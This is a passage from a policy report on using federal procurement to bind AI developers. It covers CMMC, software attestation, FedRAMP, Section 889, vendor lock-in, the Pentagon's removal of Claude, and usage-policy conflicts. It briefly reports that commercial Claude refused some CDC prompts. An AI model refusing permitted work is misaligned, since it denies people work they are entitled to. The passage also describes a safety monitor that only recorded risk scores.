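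Besides postponing a deadline, the department issued a companion memo telling officials to remove requirements for outside and government-led certification from solicitations and existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. Under the Department of War's revised purchasing rules, contracting officers must remove these requirements from an existing contract before next extending it, or at its next scheduled administrative change. Officials may still require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Companies that had already paid for an outside assessment lost much of the advantage it gave them.

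The DoD CIO's office set up a task force and gave it 60 days to review the whole programme. The office says the review will look for ways to replace "bureaucratic compliance" with measures that suit small and non-traditional businesses. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that the group includes leaders from the Pentagon's acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House. Davies would not name them, but she promised to publish the task force's report.

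The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies told a conference in September that over half favoured the pause. The responses are useful evidence of what contractors want, but they came from companies that chose to write in and would have had to pay. The assessment organisations, which stood to lose business, asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies conceded that the department still had to resolve this.

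She also objected that a certificate describes a company's security only on the day of the assessment, while attackers keep changing their methods, and that CMMC focused on data and did not cover the machinery on a production line. Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither is a reason to expect self-assessment to do better, since a company's report on itself also describes one moment and follows the same list of requirements.

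The objection about timing would be more serious for AI. A developer can replace a hosted model several times in the three years that a CMMC certificate lasts, and a certificate for the old model would mean little for the new one. An assessment of the developer's procedures might stay valid longer, if the developer kept following them. GSA's clause requires notices of changes, which are quicker than a new assessment but come from the contractor itself.

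Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed any loosening of the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). The task force's short- and medium-term steps for the programme became public on 27 October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The date set for the second phase passed two weeks later with the suspension in place.

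### Back to the company's own word

The original clause remains in force, including its flow-down requirement, and the government still inspects selected companies. Other companies again show compliance through a self-assessment and an annual affirmation. As NCMBC observes, an affirmation is a representation to the government, so the programme now depends more on whether companies assess themselves accurately.

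There is reason to doubt that contractors comply with the rules. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two industry surveys from August 2026, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, in which contractors were more confident of their compliance than they could demonstrate. Both companies sell products or services to contractors that need to comply, so they gain if contractors feel unprepared. But their findings agree with audits by the inspector general, who had nothing to sell.

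CMMC has an advantage over an ordinary flow-down clause because a subcontractor affirms its own compliance to the government, even though the two have no contract, and a false affirmation can lead to liability under the False Claims Act. Under GSA's AI clause, the prime contractor instead collects the subcontractors' attestations as part of its own records. If a developer affirmed its practices directly to GSA, the agency would know exactly what the developer had promised without depending on a reseller's files.

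Still, a company that wrongly believes it meets all 110 requirements may escape liability, and its incorrect score stays on record until somebody checks. An outside assessor would catch the mistake without having to prove what anyone believed.

The Pentagon also had a detailed standard to check suppliers against, NIST SP 800-171, but it would cover only some of what an AI developer needs to do. The standard is meant to protect the government's information on a company's systems. It could help keep claimants' details safe on a developer's servers, but it wouldn't require the developer to guard its own model weights, which are not the government's information. It also has no requirements for how a model should behave or what its developer should test before release. An agency that wanted those things would need a new standard, and would have to apply it to companies that need government work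 less than most of the Pentagon's suppliers do. The Pentagon has just backed down over a standard its suppliers had already accepted.

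## Did dealing directly with software makers and cloud hosts work better?

Dealing directly with software makers and cloud hosts bypassed the resellers and also subjected cloud services to outside inspection. Civilian agencies authorised cloud services and collected security statements from software producers, so they depended less on each contractor to pass a term along. Congress took the blunter step of banning equipment from named Chinese companies. None of these measures covered how a developer trains a model, though parts of each could be adapted to do so.

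### Statements from the software's producer

In 2020 attackers got into several federal agencies through a tainted update to SolarWinds' network management software. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, and OMB followed in September 2022 with memo M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. Under the memo, agencies could use software only if its producer attested that it followed secure development practices set out by NIST. The attestation had to come from the producer even if the agency had bought the software from a reseller.

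The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a standard form, and its 2023 draft asked producers to affirm about 18 practices, according to Wiley's *CISA Seeks Comments on New Security Attestation for Software Procurements*. LexBlog's *CISA Releases Draft Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* (2023) says the draft also covered software that its maker changes continuously, such as online services, which the memo had not mentioned. A hosted AI model fits that description. CISA released the final form in March 2024. The National Law Review explains that agencies had three months from the form's approval to collect attestations for critical software and six months for all other software.

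The government relied mainly on the signature, and the agency did not have to inspect a producer that had signed. The signer had to be an employee with authority to bind the company, and JD Supra's *CISA Releases Proposed Security Attestation Form for Software Producers* notes that a false statement could be a crime. A producer could submit an outside assessor's documentation instead. According to the Department of Commerce's *Procedures for the Collection of Attestations* (2024), a producer that could not attest could give the agency a plan for closing the gaps.

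It is hard to tell how many producers signed. CISA keeps the forms in an online repository, the *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, which the federal data catalogue lists as non-public. There seems to be no published count of attestations, or of those that anyone checked.

The attestation also covered only the code a producer had developed itself, and agencies did not have to collect separate statements from the makers of other components in the product. In the benefit-letter example, the application maker would have attested to its own code, whoever held the prime contract. The model developer would probably have given the agency no attestation, unless the agency also used one of the developer's own products, such as a chatbot.

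Even producers that signed could not always tell which agencies used their software. An early version of the form required them to notify "all impacted agencies" if an attestation stopped being true. An industry coalition objected that one agency might use a product to serve others without the vendor's knowledge. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*, CISA narrowed the duty to agencies that had received the producer's form.

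Agencies could ask for more evidence, including a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software's components. If a flaw turns up in a widely used component, an agency with SBOMs can look up which of its products contain that component. If SBOMs also listed AI models, the benefits agency could see whose model was inside its letter tool, which the federal inventory of AI uses doesn't record. The agency would not learn from the SBOM how the developer had trained or tested that model.

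### Why OMB withdrew the mandate

On 23 January 2026 OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded M-22-18 and its companion memo. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he wrote that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The policy had also, he wrote, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and neglected insecure hardware.

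Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and decide how to make sure both are secure. They may keep using the attestation form and may require producers to supply a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, that SBOM should cover the system actually running, which would matter for a hosted AI model.

The mandate had looked weak for some time. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already dropped a Biden directive to write the attestation process into the FAR. Without a FAR clause, producers' main reason to sign attestations was to keep selling to the government.

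The policy had no published results, so "unproven" is a fair description. But the final deadline for collecting forms fell around September 2024, so the full mandate had run for only about sixteen months, and Vought's memo cites no evidence that it had failed. His complaint about hardware is a reason to add hardware requirements but doesn't explain why agencies should stop asking about software.

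Letting each agency decide for itself could also create practical problems. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. A producer that used to complete one form may now have to answer different questions from each agency. A large model developer could ignore one benefits agency's questionnaire much more easily than a condition for selling to the whole government.

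### What a FedRAMP authorization covers

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. The cloud provider first draws a boundary around the machines, software and connections that handle federal data. An independent assessor then tests the security measures inside it against a NIST catalogue, checking, for example, who can log in, how quickly the provider repairs flaws and whether it would notice an intruder. The number of measures required depends on how much harm a breach could do, which FedRAMP rates as Low, Moderate or High. After authorization, the provider must keep monitoring the service and reporting on it.

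The maker of an application that runs on an authorised service can rely on part of that service's security assessment. If the letter tool runs in an authorised cloud, its maker doesn't have to prove again that the data centre has guards or that the host encrypts its disks. The maker still has to show that its own part is secure, including the tool's user accounts and the way it stores drafts. The agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and give the whole system an authorization to operate.

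In June 2025 Amazon announced that agencies could use Anthropic's Claude for FedRAMP High workloads in its government cloud. This is variant B, where a cloud company hosts the developer's model. An agency could infer that assessors had tested the servers and access controls around Claude to FedRAMP's strictest level, but not whether Claude gives correct answers, what Anthropic trained it on, or which dangers Anthropic tested for before release.

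Amazon's security measures protect the copy of the model on its servers from theft, but the authorization doesn't cover the developer's own copies, which are on systems outside the boundary.

However, FedRAMP can reach a company that has no contract with the government. A host applies because it wants federal customers, and it has to meet FedRAMP's requirements itself, whichever reseller handles the orders. A contract clause can then refer to the authorization instead of listing security duties. A FAR proposal from June 2026 would do this for CUI, the category of information in the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. Cassidy, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* that a contractor storing CUI with a cloud provider would have to make sure the provider met at least FedRAMP's Moderate requirements. Subcontractors would also report incidents directly to the government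 within 72 hours, and tell the contractor above them.

### A faster route for AI services

FedRAMP used to be very slow. By mid-2024 it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years and had a backlog of more than 75, according to FedRAMP (2025). By July 2025 it had completed 114 authorisations in that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total, as GSA announced that August. A new pilot called FedRAMP 20x replaces much of the written documentation with security indicators that software can check automatically. Only four services had come through the pilot by then, so most of the improvement had other causes.

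Later in August 2025, GSA gave priority in the pilot to conversational AI services for everyday use by federal workers. A service had to be in demand among agencies, available through GSA's main catalogue, and able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months of qualifying.

The first service on the priority list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. FedRAMP recorded that the service guaranteed "data separation and protection" and that more than five large agencies wanted it. OpenAI planned to complete a Low-level authorization by early November. That level is for information whose loss would do limited harm, so it might not be enough for letters containing claimants' incomes. Still, FedRAMP was dealing directly with a model developer, since OpenAI both developed and hosted the model.

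The pilot's second phase admitted these AI services along with companies that had passed the first phase and a few other kinds of tool. It received 14 qualifying submissions and granted its first authorizations on 6 March 2026. Six more providers had been authorized by 27 April, according to FedRAMP (2026). These numbers are small and include services unrelated to AI. FedRAMP also concluded that the approach adapts easily to higher security levels, but it was judging its own pilot. Quick approvals also don't show whether the automated checks catch as many weaknesses as the older process.

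### Section 889: a ban on named suppliers

Section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019 covers certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment and services from five Chinese companies (Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua) and their affiliates. Lawyers divide its main prohibition into Part A, on what the government buys, and Part B, on what its contractors use.

Part A, in force since August 2019, forbids agencies to buy a product or service that relies on the banned equipment as an essential component. Part B, which took effect a year later, forbids them to contract with a company that uses such products or services anywhere in its business, even in work unrelated to the government, so a contractor could lose eligibility because of a Huawei network in an overseas office.

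Part A flows down to every subcontractor, but Part B binds only the prime contractor. The interim rule for Part B, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), explains that the statute forbids an agency to "enter into a contract" with a user of the equipment, and agencies contract only with prime contractors. So the application maker may not build the letter tool on Huawei equipment but may keep Huawei equipment for its other work.

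The flow-down wording avoids some of the problems with GSA's AI clause. The current version, in the Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026), requires contractors to put the ban into all subcontracts "and other contractual instruments", expressly including those for commercial products and services. A supplier would find it hard to avoid the ban by arguing that its standard licence is not a subcontract.

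A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" before stating that it complies with Part B. It must check the information it already has, but it doesn't need to conduct an audit. A company that never asked its suppliers where their equipment came from may therefore truthfully report that it found nothing. The June 2026 FAR proposal would apply the same standard to Part A, which currently requires no inquiry before a bidder makes its statement.

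### What the ban cost and whether companies complied

The agencies behind the 2020 rule estimated that Part B would cost the public at least $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. About $11 billion of the first-year figure came from a single assumption about paperwork. The agencies supposed that 102,792 contractors would each make 378 statements a year and spend three hours on each, at $94.76 an hour:

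102,792 × 378 × 3 × $94.76 ≈ $11 billion

Six weeks later a second rule let companies make the statement once a year, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *FAR Council Publishes Interim Rule Prohibiting Contracts with Entities Using Certain Telecommunications* (2020). That should have removed most of the expense. But the $12 billion estimate left out the cost of finding and replacing banned equipment, because the agencies had no reliable data. The real cost could be much lower or higher.

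Most companies in GSA's main catalogue accepted the terms quickly. By the end of August 2020, 81% of the more than 10,000 companies had agreed to add them to their contracts, according to PubKGroup's *"Huawei Ban" Means Contract Modifications*. The Pentagon needed longer, and its two-year waiver from Part B ended on 30 September 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *Expired* (2022).

Contractors that accepted the terms did not always comply with them. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (2023) examined 34 contracts in that catalogue and found banned items on the price lists of four. The audit also covered the earlier ban on Kaspersky software. GSA's own automated keyword search flagged 2,787 items between 2018 and 2022. Specialists reviewed them and found that 32, spread over 23 contracts, were banned. All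 23 contractors had certified that they did not supply such items.

Those 23 were only the ones GSA caught, so they can't be used to estimate how often certifications were false. But they show that companies could offer banned products despite a certification. One reseller uploaded the same banned item repeatedly between August 2020 and September 2021. GSA's guidance suggested letters of concern for repeat offenders and, only at the fourth offence, a notice that the company's contract would not be extended. The inspector general asked for stronger penalties and refunds to agencies that had bought the items, and GSA agreed.

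Other parts of the government also trusted suppliers' statements. Washington Technology's *Are agencies doing enough to enforce Section 889?* (2023) describes a dispute in which competitors complained that the Department of Veterans Affairs had accepted self-certification for Lenovo computers without investigating. Lenovo is not one of the five named companies, so the competitors had to argue about how the ban applied to its products. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* lets contracting officers rely on a bidder's statement unless they have an independent reason to doubt it, even under a related ban that protects nuclear missions.

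Some evidence suggests that the ban worked on government networks. Four of the six agencies covered by GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026) reported no banned equipment connected to their IT networks, and the Defense and Energy departments reported finding little. GAO did not say how much banned equipment the agencies had before the ban, and agencies may keep equipment they bought before it. The findings cover the agencies' own networks, so they don't show whether contractors stopped using Huawei equipment under Part B.

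### Which method could reach a model developer?

| Method | Companies it reached | Who checked | Legal basis and position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer attestation | Makers of finished software | Usually the company itself | OMB memo; optional for agencies since January |
| FedRAMP | Cloud hosts | Independent assessors and FedRAMP | Statute since 2022; faster route under trial |
| Section 889 | All tiers for Part A, prime contractors for Part B | Mostly the company itself, with some searches by GSA | Statute; in force |

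A statute probably helps a requirement last, but it isn't essential. FedRAMP ran on an OMB memo for about a decade before Congress wrote it into law. Section 889 also had an unusual political advantage, because few people in Washington would lobby for Huawei, whereas attestation forms applied to American software companies that could lobby against them.

FedRAMP is the best template for checking developers. An AI version could also cover the systems where a developer trains and stores its models, and its procedures for testing and releasing them. FedRAMP could start with its priority route for AI, which already has conditions besides security, and offer faster review to developers that supply evidence of testing. OpenAI's application suggests that developers will cooperate when authorization opens a market. In variant B, though, the cloud company applies, so FedRAMP would have to require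 evidence from the developer as well. That could need new legal authority, because FedRAMP exists to assess the security of cloud services.

An attestation would be quicker to introduce. The government could require each developer to sign one for its own model, even when another company sells the product containing it, and could publish the list of signatories. The old policy did neither. A published statement would at least let customers and employees compare a developer's promises with its conduct, but the record of Section 889 is a reason not to rely on signatures alone.

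The ban has the widest reach. Congress could forbid agencies to buy any product containing a model whose developer had not signed the attestation or passed the assessment. Contractors would pass down a simple prohibition, and the application maker would only have to know whose model it used and whether the developer was on the approved list. This would work even in variant C, where the developer has published its model and signs nothing. If that developer didn't care about government sales, the application maker would have to choose another model. Agencies would have fewer models to choose from and might lose some good ones.

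A contractor might also fail to recognise an excluded model that another company had retrained and renamed. A reasonable inquiry into the contractor's own records would probably not reveal this. An SBOM that named the original model would help, if the company that retrained the model filled in the list honestly.

The government can already exclude suppliers without a new statute for each one. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, officials can order agencies to remove or stop buying a named company's products, and contractors must check for new orders every three months. The Act concerns risks such as sabotage and data theft, so a developer's careless testing would not normally be grounds for an order. If Congress widened that power to cover safety, officials could also use it against developers for reasons unrelated to safety, a serious concern after the Pentagon's exclusion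 of Anthropic. A published standard, with a way for an excluded developer to qualify again, would make such misuse harder. Section 889 has neither, because it bans companies by name even if they improve their products.

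## Can a buyer that depends on a supplier still enforce its terms?

A buyer's strongest remedy against a supplier that breaks its terms is to stop buying, but that threat is credible only if the buyer can manage without the supplier. A buyer faces vendor lock-in when replacing the supplier would be expensive or slow. Suppose the benefits agency learns that the model developer has withheld test results it promised. If replacing the model would cost $400,000 and the agency thinks the results are worth $100,000, it will probably complain and keep the tool. A developer that can make the same estimate has little reason to hand over the results.

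An agency that can't leave its supplier may also have to keep paying after it learns of the breach, which under *Escobar* weakens a later False Claims Act case.

### What makes a model hard to replace

In principle, a model is one of the easier parts of an AI tool to replace, because the application maker can often send its prompts to another developer's model by changing a few lines of code. Most of the cost of switching comes from what the application maker and the agency have built around the old model.

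The maker of the letter tool may have spent months finding instructions that stop one model from inventing legal grounds, and another model may respond to them differently. The agency's tests also need revision after a switch, because its staff wrote them with the old model's typical mistakes in mind. Even two versions of a model from the same developer can behave differently. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes an example at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The centers were using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the version Anthropic adapts for government, and it refused some of their prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

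Stored data can also tie a tool to one model. Software that searches an archive of past letters often converts each letter into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so an application maker that switches models may have to convert the whole archive again. The agency can take its letters to a new supplier, but it usually can't take a closed model that the developer adjusted using those letters.

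Security approval can take longer than any of this. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support Top Secret projects, according to the court's order, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. A benefits agency can use a supplier without that clearance, but it needs a model on an authorised cloud service, which narrows the choice. Its caseworkers also need time to learn which errors the new model tends to make.

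In variant C, where the application maker runs a downloaded model, the agency hardly depends on the developer, because the copy keeps working whatever the developer does. But the agency also can't withhold payment from the developer, because it pays the developer nothing. In variant B, a cloud company that hosts several models makes it easier to switch developers but may make it harder to leave the cloud company.

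### Agencies have kept suppliers after serious failures

Lock-in was a problem in government software long before foundation models. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) examined restrictive licences, whose terms make it expensive or impossible to run a vendor's software on another company's cloud. Officials at five of the six agencies GAO reviewed said such licences had raised their costs or limited their choice of cloud provider. When agencies moved software to the cloud, some vendors wanted them to buy its licences again. GAO recommended that all six agencies improve how they manage these restrictions, which suggests few had planned for them before signing.

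Microsoft is the clearest case of a supplier that kept its government business after a serious security failure. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Many agencies still run their email, documents and user accounts on Microsoft products.

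The government won some concessions without leaving Microsoft. The company gave customers free access to security logs that it had sold as a premium feature, and it began a company-wide security programme. Public investigation can therefore change the conduct of a supplier that agencies can't replace, but this investigation began only after senior officials' email was stolen.

Free products can also lead to dependence. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had offered agencies free security upgrades after the SolarWinds attack. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to start paying when the trial ended, because removing the upgrades would be disruptive.

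### M-25-22 and the one-dollar deals

OMB's memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, tells agencies to prepare, before they sign a contract, for the supplier's departure. Contracts should provide for knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and transparent pricing. Agencies should also consider whether a product will work with other companies' systems. For the letter tool, this could mean receiving the letters, instructions and tests in a form a competitor could use, and knowing the price after the first year.

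These terms work better for data than for models. The developer of a closed model won't hand over its weights, so in practice portability covers only the agency's own material and perhaps some custom work. GSA's AI clause requires the contractor to delete any weights adjusted for an agency unless the agency asks to keep them before the contract ends. Switching models still means adapting instructions and tests to the new one, whatever the contract says.

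GSA's introductory deals with developers are a useful test of the memo. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their products for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. These deals came before the memo applied to new solicitations, which was about the start of October. They reduced the risk of lock-in in one respect, because an agency could try several models at almost no cost and avoid depending on one. But an agency can't tell from a $1 price what it will pay once its staff rely on the product.

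A nominal price also makes the usual contract remedies nearly worthless. If an agency is paying $1, it can withhold only $1. Under the 25% cap in GSA's AI clause, the contractor would owe at most 25 cents towards decommissioning. The clause came after the first deals, but the same would be true of any similar offer made now. The fixed penalties of the False Claims Act would still have some force if the government could prove a knowing falsehood.

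Anthropic's replacement deal of October 2026 offered only a 40% discount. An agency whose use would cost $1 million at the ordinary price now pays $600,000, where a year earlier it might have paid $1. It is not clear how many agencies paid the higher prices, changed models or stopped using them. Anthropic's renewal would also be a poor measure of lock-in, because a presidential order had made many agencies stop using Claude earlier in the year. Google's introductory price was due to last until the end of 2026.

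### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A senior official quoted in the article predicted that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain". An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) conceded that replacing it quickly would be difficult because other developers were "just behind" in specialised government applications. The Pentagon went ahead with the removal after Anthropic refused to permit every lawful use of its model.

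Civilian agencies moved fastest after President Trump told every agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management announced an immediate block on Claude, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Blocking a website takes minutes, so these dates show how soon agencies could cut off access but give little evidence of how well their staff worked afterwards.

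The Pentagon had more to remove, and in an early March memo its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to take Anthropic's products off all its systems and networks. The memo barred waivers. Only the chief information officer could grant temporary exemptions, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", to offices that could show they had no viable alternative. On 26 March a court blocked part of the exclusion but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and the move away from Anthropic continued.

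*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays reports that Claude supported military operations in Iran after the president's order. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models. The Marine Corps could act sooner. On 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, the military's Palantir-supplied platform for intelligence and operations (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*).

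In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 180 days ended at the start of September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of classified work had already moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said the Maven and other Palantir work had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month.

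The Pentagon, the most heavily integrated buyer in the government, needed about six months to move nine-tenths of its classified work. That is slow for an agency that has to stop a breach, but much faster than most replacements of government software, and officials in February had expected serious trouble. The Pentagon had advantages that a benefits agency lacks, including orders from the president, several developers competing for the work, and the authority to make its contractors help.

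Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to call the change a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. That comparison isn't a fair test of the replacement models either, because the official attributed the difference to features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, such as the ability to build agents.

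The government also still wanted Anthropic's best model. In April, while the removal was under way, news reports cited in the court's order indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. A buyer that replaces its current model may still need the excluded developer's next one.

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. An agency that keeps a second model tested and approved can credibly threaten to switch suppliers. It must pay for tests and approvals it may never use, but this is probably the cheapest protection against lock-in for an important system. Interest in other suppliers has already spread beyond the large developers. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that small defence AI companies were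 suddenly getting calls from generals and investors.

In September, a federal appeals court voted 2-1 to leave Anthropic's exclusion in place. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon does not have to buy Claude again.

### What contractors had to undo

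Companies that had built Claude into their own products had to do much of the work of removing it. An investor cited in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* said that ten of his firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. The Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

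Industry Trade Associations (2026), a court brief from TechNet and three other technology groups, gives the fullest account of how hard it is to replace Claude. The brief says some members would need at least six months of development and model training to reach the level of security they had with Claude, and many had found no workable substitute for some tasks. The Pentagon had 180 days for its own systems, but the groups say officials wanted contractors to begin complying within days or weeks.

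Contractors also had to find out where they had used Claude. Some had used it to write code, and often they couldn't tell which lines it had helped write. Such code can't be cleanly removed from a finished product. Others had used it to test their software against government security standards. The brief says a contractor therefore had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract".

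The associations supported Anthropic in the lawsuit, and their members would save money if the exclusion ended, so the brief may focus on the hardest cases. It gives no total cost in dollars. Its account is still plausible, and it suggests a limit on using switching to enforce a safety term. Banning all use of a developer costs far more than replacing the model inside one product. The benefits agency needs only the replacement, and should write its contract so that if the developer breaches the safety term, the application maker has to change the model in the letter tool but doesn't have to search its old code.

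### Is the government too small a customer to set terms?

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year. That was roughly 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue Anthropic reported in February 2026, and the share has shrunk as the company has grown. A developer could lose a contract of that size without much trouble. On these figures, the sceptics are right that a single agency, even the largest, can't dictate how a developer trains a model for all its customers.

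But the government can affect more of a supplier's revenue than its direct contracts provide. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures against it could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The second figure is at least twenty times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate because it had to prove harm, but the difference is so large that most of the government's leverage must have come from its power over other companies' purchases. An ordinary safety clause doesn't use that power, because a developer that breaches it risks only the business under that contract.

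Having the government as a customer also brings prestige. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts after the Pentagon's action, and according to Federal Times the company said the designation had damaged its reputation before its planned stock market listing. The Pentagon's lawyers replied that Anthropic's valuation had gone up. The judge attributed the rise to her order suspending the measures, but it still makes the reputational harm hard to measure. The one-dollar deals are better evidence that developers value government customers for more than the money they pay now. The developers may want the endorsement, or they may expect to charge more later.

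If depending on a supplier makes it harder for a buyer to enforce its terms, an agency has the most bargaining power before it adopts a product. A developer eager for its first large government customers might agree to disclose test results to win them, but it has less reason to agree once thousands of caseworkers depend on its model. GSA can use this power better than a single agency because it negotiates for all agencies at once. In 2025, it used much of that power to get low prices.

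Even an extreme threat may do little to change a supplier's terms. Anthropic stood to lose far more than the contract, yet it refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon got the terms it wanted by switching suppliers. Anthropic regarded those restrictions as essential to its purpose, so other developers might give way sooner on matters they care about less.

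The Pentagon could do that because other developers would accept its terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns. But permitting every lawful use is much easier for a developer than running expensive tests or delaying a release. If every leading developer refused to accept such requirements, even an agency that could switch models overnight would have no supplier that met its terms.

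## What happens when the developer's terms conflict with the government's?

A government's contract terms and a developer's usage policy can contradict each other and both remain in force, because each binds only the parties that agreed to it. Suppose the developer of the model behind the benefit letters forbids its customers to let the model decide claims without human review. The agency's contract with the prime contractor permits any lawful use of the tool, and the law allows automatic decisions. If the agency stops reviewing decisions, it has broken no promise, but the application maker has probably breached the developer's terms, and the developer can cut off the application maker's access if it finds out.

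In this kind of conflict, the developer sets a safety limit and the government's term would remove it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began this way, so it tests how far each side's terms can be passed along through the companies between them. Even a term that reaches every company in the chain can leave the product less safe.

### How Anthropic's policy reached the military

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, those companies agreed to a version of Anthropic's usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's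 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of lethal autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a target on its own, decides that it meets the criteria for attack and launches the strike.

Anthropic's policy had the same weakness as a flow-down clause. The California court called it "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. If the military had used Claude for mass surveillance through a partner's platform, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it, and its clearest claim would have been against the partner.

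After Anthropic learned of one military operation, one of its executives raised a question about Claude's part in it with a company that supplied software to the Pentagon. The administrative record doesn't show whether the executive doubted the legality of the use or Claude's ability to do the job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, one that left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

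Limits trained into a model are passed down the supply chain more reliably than limits in a contract, because every copy of the model has them and nobody down the chain has to sign anything. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written constitution of general principles. The commercial version also has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a monitor that only recorded risk scores, and Anthropic couldn't see them. An agency can write into its contract that its own terms override the usage policy, but the model can still refuse a request.

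### The order to permit "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW [Department of War] contract through which AI services are procured".

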